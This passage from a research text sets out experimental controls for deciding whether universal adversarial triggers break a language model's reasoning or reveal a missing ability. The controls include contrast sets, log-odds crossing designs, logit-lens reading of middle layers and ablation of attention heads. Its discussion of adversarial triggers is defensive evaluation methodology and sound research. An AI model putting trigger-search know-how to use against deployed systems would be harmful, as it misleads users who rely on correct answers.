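Contrast sets are a ready source of relevant changes. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines them as groups of examples close to an original example, with edits that usually change the correct answer. A model is consistent on a group only if it gets every example right. If its answers are independent, the imaginary model without the ability would be consistent on about 5% of pairs before the attack, compared with 91% for the other two. With the trigger, all three would score between 10% and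 12%. Consistency can therefore detect a missing ability, but it does not distinguish an added bias from disrupted inference.

There is some evidence that influences on a language model can add up, as they do when $d$ is zero. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers that fit a certain personality. They also steered it by pushing its internal activity in a chosen direction. They modelled the examples as evidence and the steering as a constant shift in the log-odds. For steering strengths not used in the fitting, their model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities. But the experiment did not include a trigger or a reasoning task.

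Log-probabilities can also reveal effects that accuracy misses. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) added irrelevant details to physics problems and used algebra software to prove that the details could not affect the answer. One problem asks for an object's kinetic energy and mentions the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly with all four floor areas tested, but it assigned the correct answer only about 36% as much probability with an area of 80 m² as with 10 m². In half of the 140 groups of problems, changing the irrelevant detail lowered this probability by at least 39%. The relevant facts stayed the same within each group, so the study measures the effect of the irrelevant detail but not $b$ or $d$.

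The crossed design has practical limits. A company may not reveal its model's probabilities, so the experimenter has to estimate them from repeated runs. If "yes" never appears in 100 runs, the experimenter cannot calculate the log-odds. Choosing a mild trigger that keeps every probability away from 0% and 100% helps. A reasoning model also has to write out its reasoning for every run, so each estimate needs many complete responses.

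A large $b$ does not prove that a model reasons either. The changed facts may contain new word clues, as "vegetables" did for "carrots". Both versions of the problem about Ann use the same words, but a model can still answer from the one statement that mentions her. Adding questions about Bob, who is in the middle, would make this shortcut less useful.

### Reading and changing the middle layers

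If a trigger disrupts working inference, the network may compute the correct answer in its middle layers but fail to output it. An experimenter can look for the answer in those layers, and can remove the trigger's contribution to see whether the correct output returns. If the model lacks the ability to reason, neither test should produce the correct answer.

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) showed language models a series of texts with wrong labels, such as positive reviews marked as negative, and then asked for the label of a new text. They used a method called the logit lens, which applies a model's final output stage to a middle layer, to see what the model would have answered at that point.

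Halawi and colleagues gave GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, prompts containing wrongly labeled examples, and it answered correctly 37.4% of the time. When they removed the contribution of every layer after the sixteenth, it answered correctly 47.7% of the time. They traced part of the harm to five attention heads that copy labels from earlier examples. Across 14 datasets, removing these heads closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between the model's accuracy after correct labels and its accuracy after wrong ones, while removing five random heads hardly helped. They had chosen the heads using a separate toy task, which makes the result more convincing.

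The recovery was far from complete, since GPT-J scored 65.5% after correct examples. Copying the wrong labels also may not have been a mistake, because the prompt seems to require them.

That doubt does not apply to Mishra and colleagues' physics problems. On 20 groups of problems where an irrelevant quantity strongly affected Qwen, disabling four attention heads in one layer removed the drop in confidence. Random changes of the same size did almost nothing, and accuracy on 40 other groups did not fall. On average, though, disabling the heads made Qwen more confident with the irrelevant quantity than without it. The same method had no reliable effect on a Llama model or a DeepSeek model, so the mechanism may be specific to Qwen.

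*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that models can give a wrong answer while the correct one is readable from their internal activity, and that strengthening the correct answer inside the network repaired most failures in most of the models tested. But an experimenter has to know the correct answer to strengthen it, and so supplies part of the solution. Removing the trigger's contribution is a fairer test because it adds no information about the answer.

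A network does not necessarily use all the information that a researcher can read from it. Suppose a layer stores the numbers 3 and 5. A probe can learn to add them and output 8, even if the network never does. A high probe score then shows only that the layer contains the information needed to compute the answer. The logit lens is a stricter test because it checks whether the network's own output stage can decode the answer from that layer.

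*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied models that play a board game by copying a model's internal activity from one position into another with a different best move. At layer 25 of 28, this switched the model's choice to the other position's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 12 when the activity came from an unrelated position. Copying the activity at layers 13, 17 or 21 changed nothing. The middle layers also contained information about whose turn it was, but changing that information did not affect the move.

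*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found a similar mismatch with a probe that detects errors in a model's working. After the researchers replaced a corrupted value, the probe flagged an error in 32–39% of cases, down from 96–100%. The model's accuracy did not improve to match, so the signal the probe detected was probably not the direct cause of the wrong answers.

The choice of layer can also mislead. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a clue in the prompt tends to be most readable in early layers, close to the clue's own tokens, regardless of where the network later uses it. An experimenter who changes the layer where the clue is most readable may therefore miss the layer where the network uses it.

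A failed intervention is also hard to interpret unless the method is known to work. Before its main experiment, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) checked whether its steering could change a model's answer at all. The steering changed none of 400 answers, so the paper drew no conclusion about which information the model uses. Without this check, the failure could have looked like evidence that the model ignored the information.

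Nobody seems to have published both steps for a universal trigger that causes reasoning errors: reading the correct answer from the model's middle layers and restoring it by removing the trigger's contribution.

### Calibration on systems with known abilities

A control experiment can lead to the wrong conclusion, so it makes sense to test it first on systems whose abilities are known. One option is a network that certainly has the ability. A tool called Tracr can produce one by converting a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs exactly that program. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) used Tracr to build networks that count letters or sort items, and then fine-tuned them.

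Fine-tuning on data with a misleading correlation changed one network's output, but the network could still count the letter "a" internally. The fine-tuning had added what the paper calls a "wrapper", located in very few neurons. In a network built to sort, fine-tuning at a very low learning rate preserved the ability to sort, but higher rates could destroy it. Brief fine-tuning can therefore hide an ability or remove it, so a control that relies on fine-tuning should use several learning rates.

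Attacking many compiled networks would measure how often a search for triggers defeats a system that has the ability, at least for small systems. The Bayes' rule calculation in the previous section assumed a figure of 80%. Nobody seems to have made this measurement with universal triggers.

The opposite option is a model that cannot have used the ability because it never received the necessary information. For example, the hypothesis-only baseline for SNLI never receives the premise, so its $b$ must be zero when an experimenter changes the premise. Yet it scores well above chance, so any control that counts above-chance accuracy as evidence of inference would wrongly give it credit. The one-word inputs of Gardner and colleagues are similarly useful because they give a rough estimate of $c$ when there is no evidence.

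Compiled networks are much smaller and more orderly than trained language models, so a control that works on them may fail on a large model. Networks trained on an artificial task with a known rule, like the one that adds up evidence for each class, are a more realistic intermediate step.

### Comparing the controls

The table shows what each explanation predicts. It combines dataset bias and the heuristics that models learn from it into one explanation, a learned shortcut. It leaves out calibration, which tests the other controls rather than the explanations.

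| Control | Learned shortcut | Feature interference | Distraction | Missing ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text of equal length | Much less harm than the trigger | Much less harm than the trigger | Little harm unless the text resembles the problem | No clear prediction |
| Retraining with the correlation removed or reversed | Trigger weakens or pushes the other way | A new search finds equally strong triggers | Little change | Still fails where shortcuts do not work |
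| Brief fine-tuning | Gap closes | Gap closes, but new triggers work | Gap closes, also for similar distractors | Gap stays, or closes through a new shortcut |
| Crossing with changed facts | Large $c$; $b$ intact if the model also uses the facts | Large $c$, or $d$ cancels $b$ | $d$ cancels $b$ | $b$ near zero without the trigger |
| Reading and changing the middle layers | Removing the word's push restores the answer | Removing the overlap restores the answer | Blocking attention to the added text restores the answer | No answer to restore |

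The cheapest useful order depends on the access that each control requires:

1. **Test neutral text with repeated runs.** This needs only the ability to send prompts. If the trigger does no more harm than filler, there is nothing further to explain.
2. **Cross the trigger with changed facts.** This also needs only prompts, though probabilities help. If $b$ is near zero without the trigger, the trigger is not the main problem, and the experimenter should check whether the format or a lack of room to compute is hiding the ability.
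3. **Train a small classifier on part of the input.** This is cheap when the training data are public, and it shows whether the data reward a shortcut.
4. **Fine-tune briefly, then search for new triggers.** A few hundred examples may be enough, but the experimenter has to be able to train the model.
5. **Read and change the middle layers.** This requires the model's weights and much more work, so the experimenter should first try the method on a network with a known algorithm.
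6. **Retrain on changed data.** This gives the most direct evidence about dataset bias, but it is practical only for small models or for developers who are training a new one anyway.
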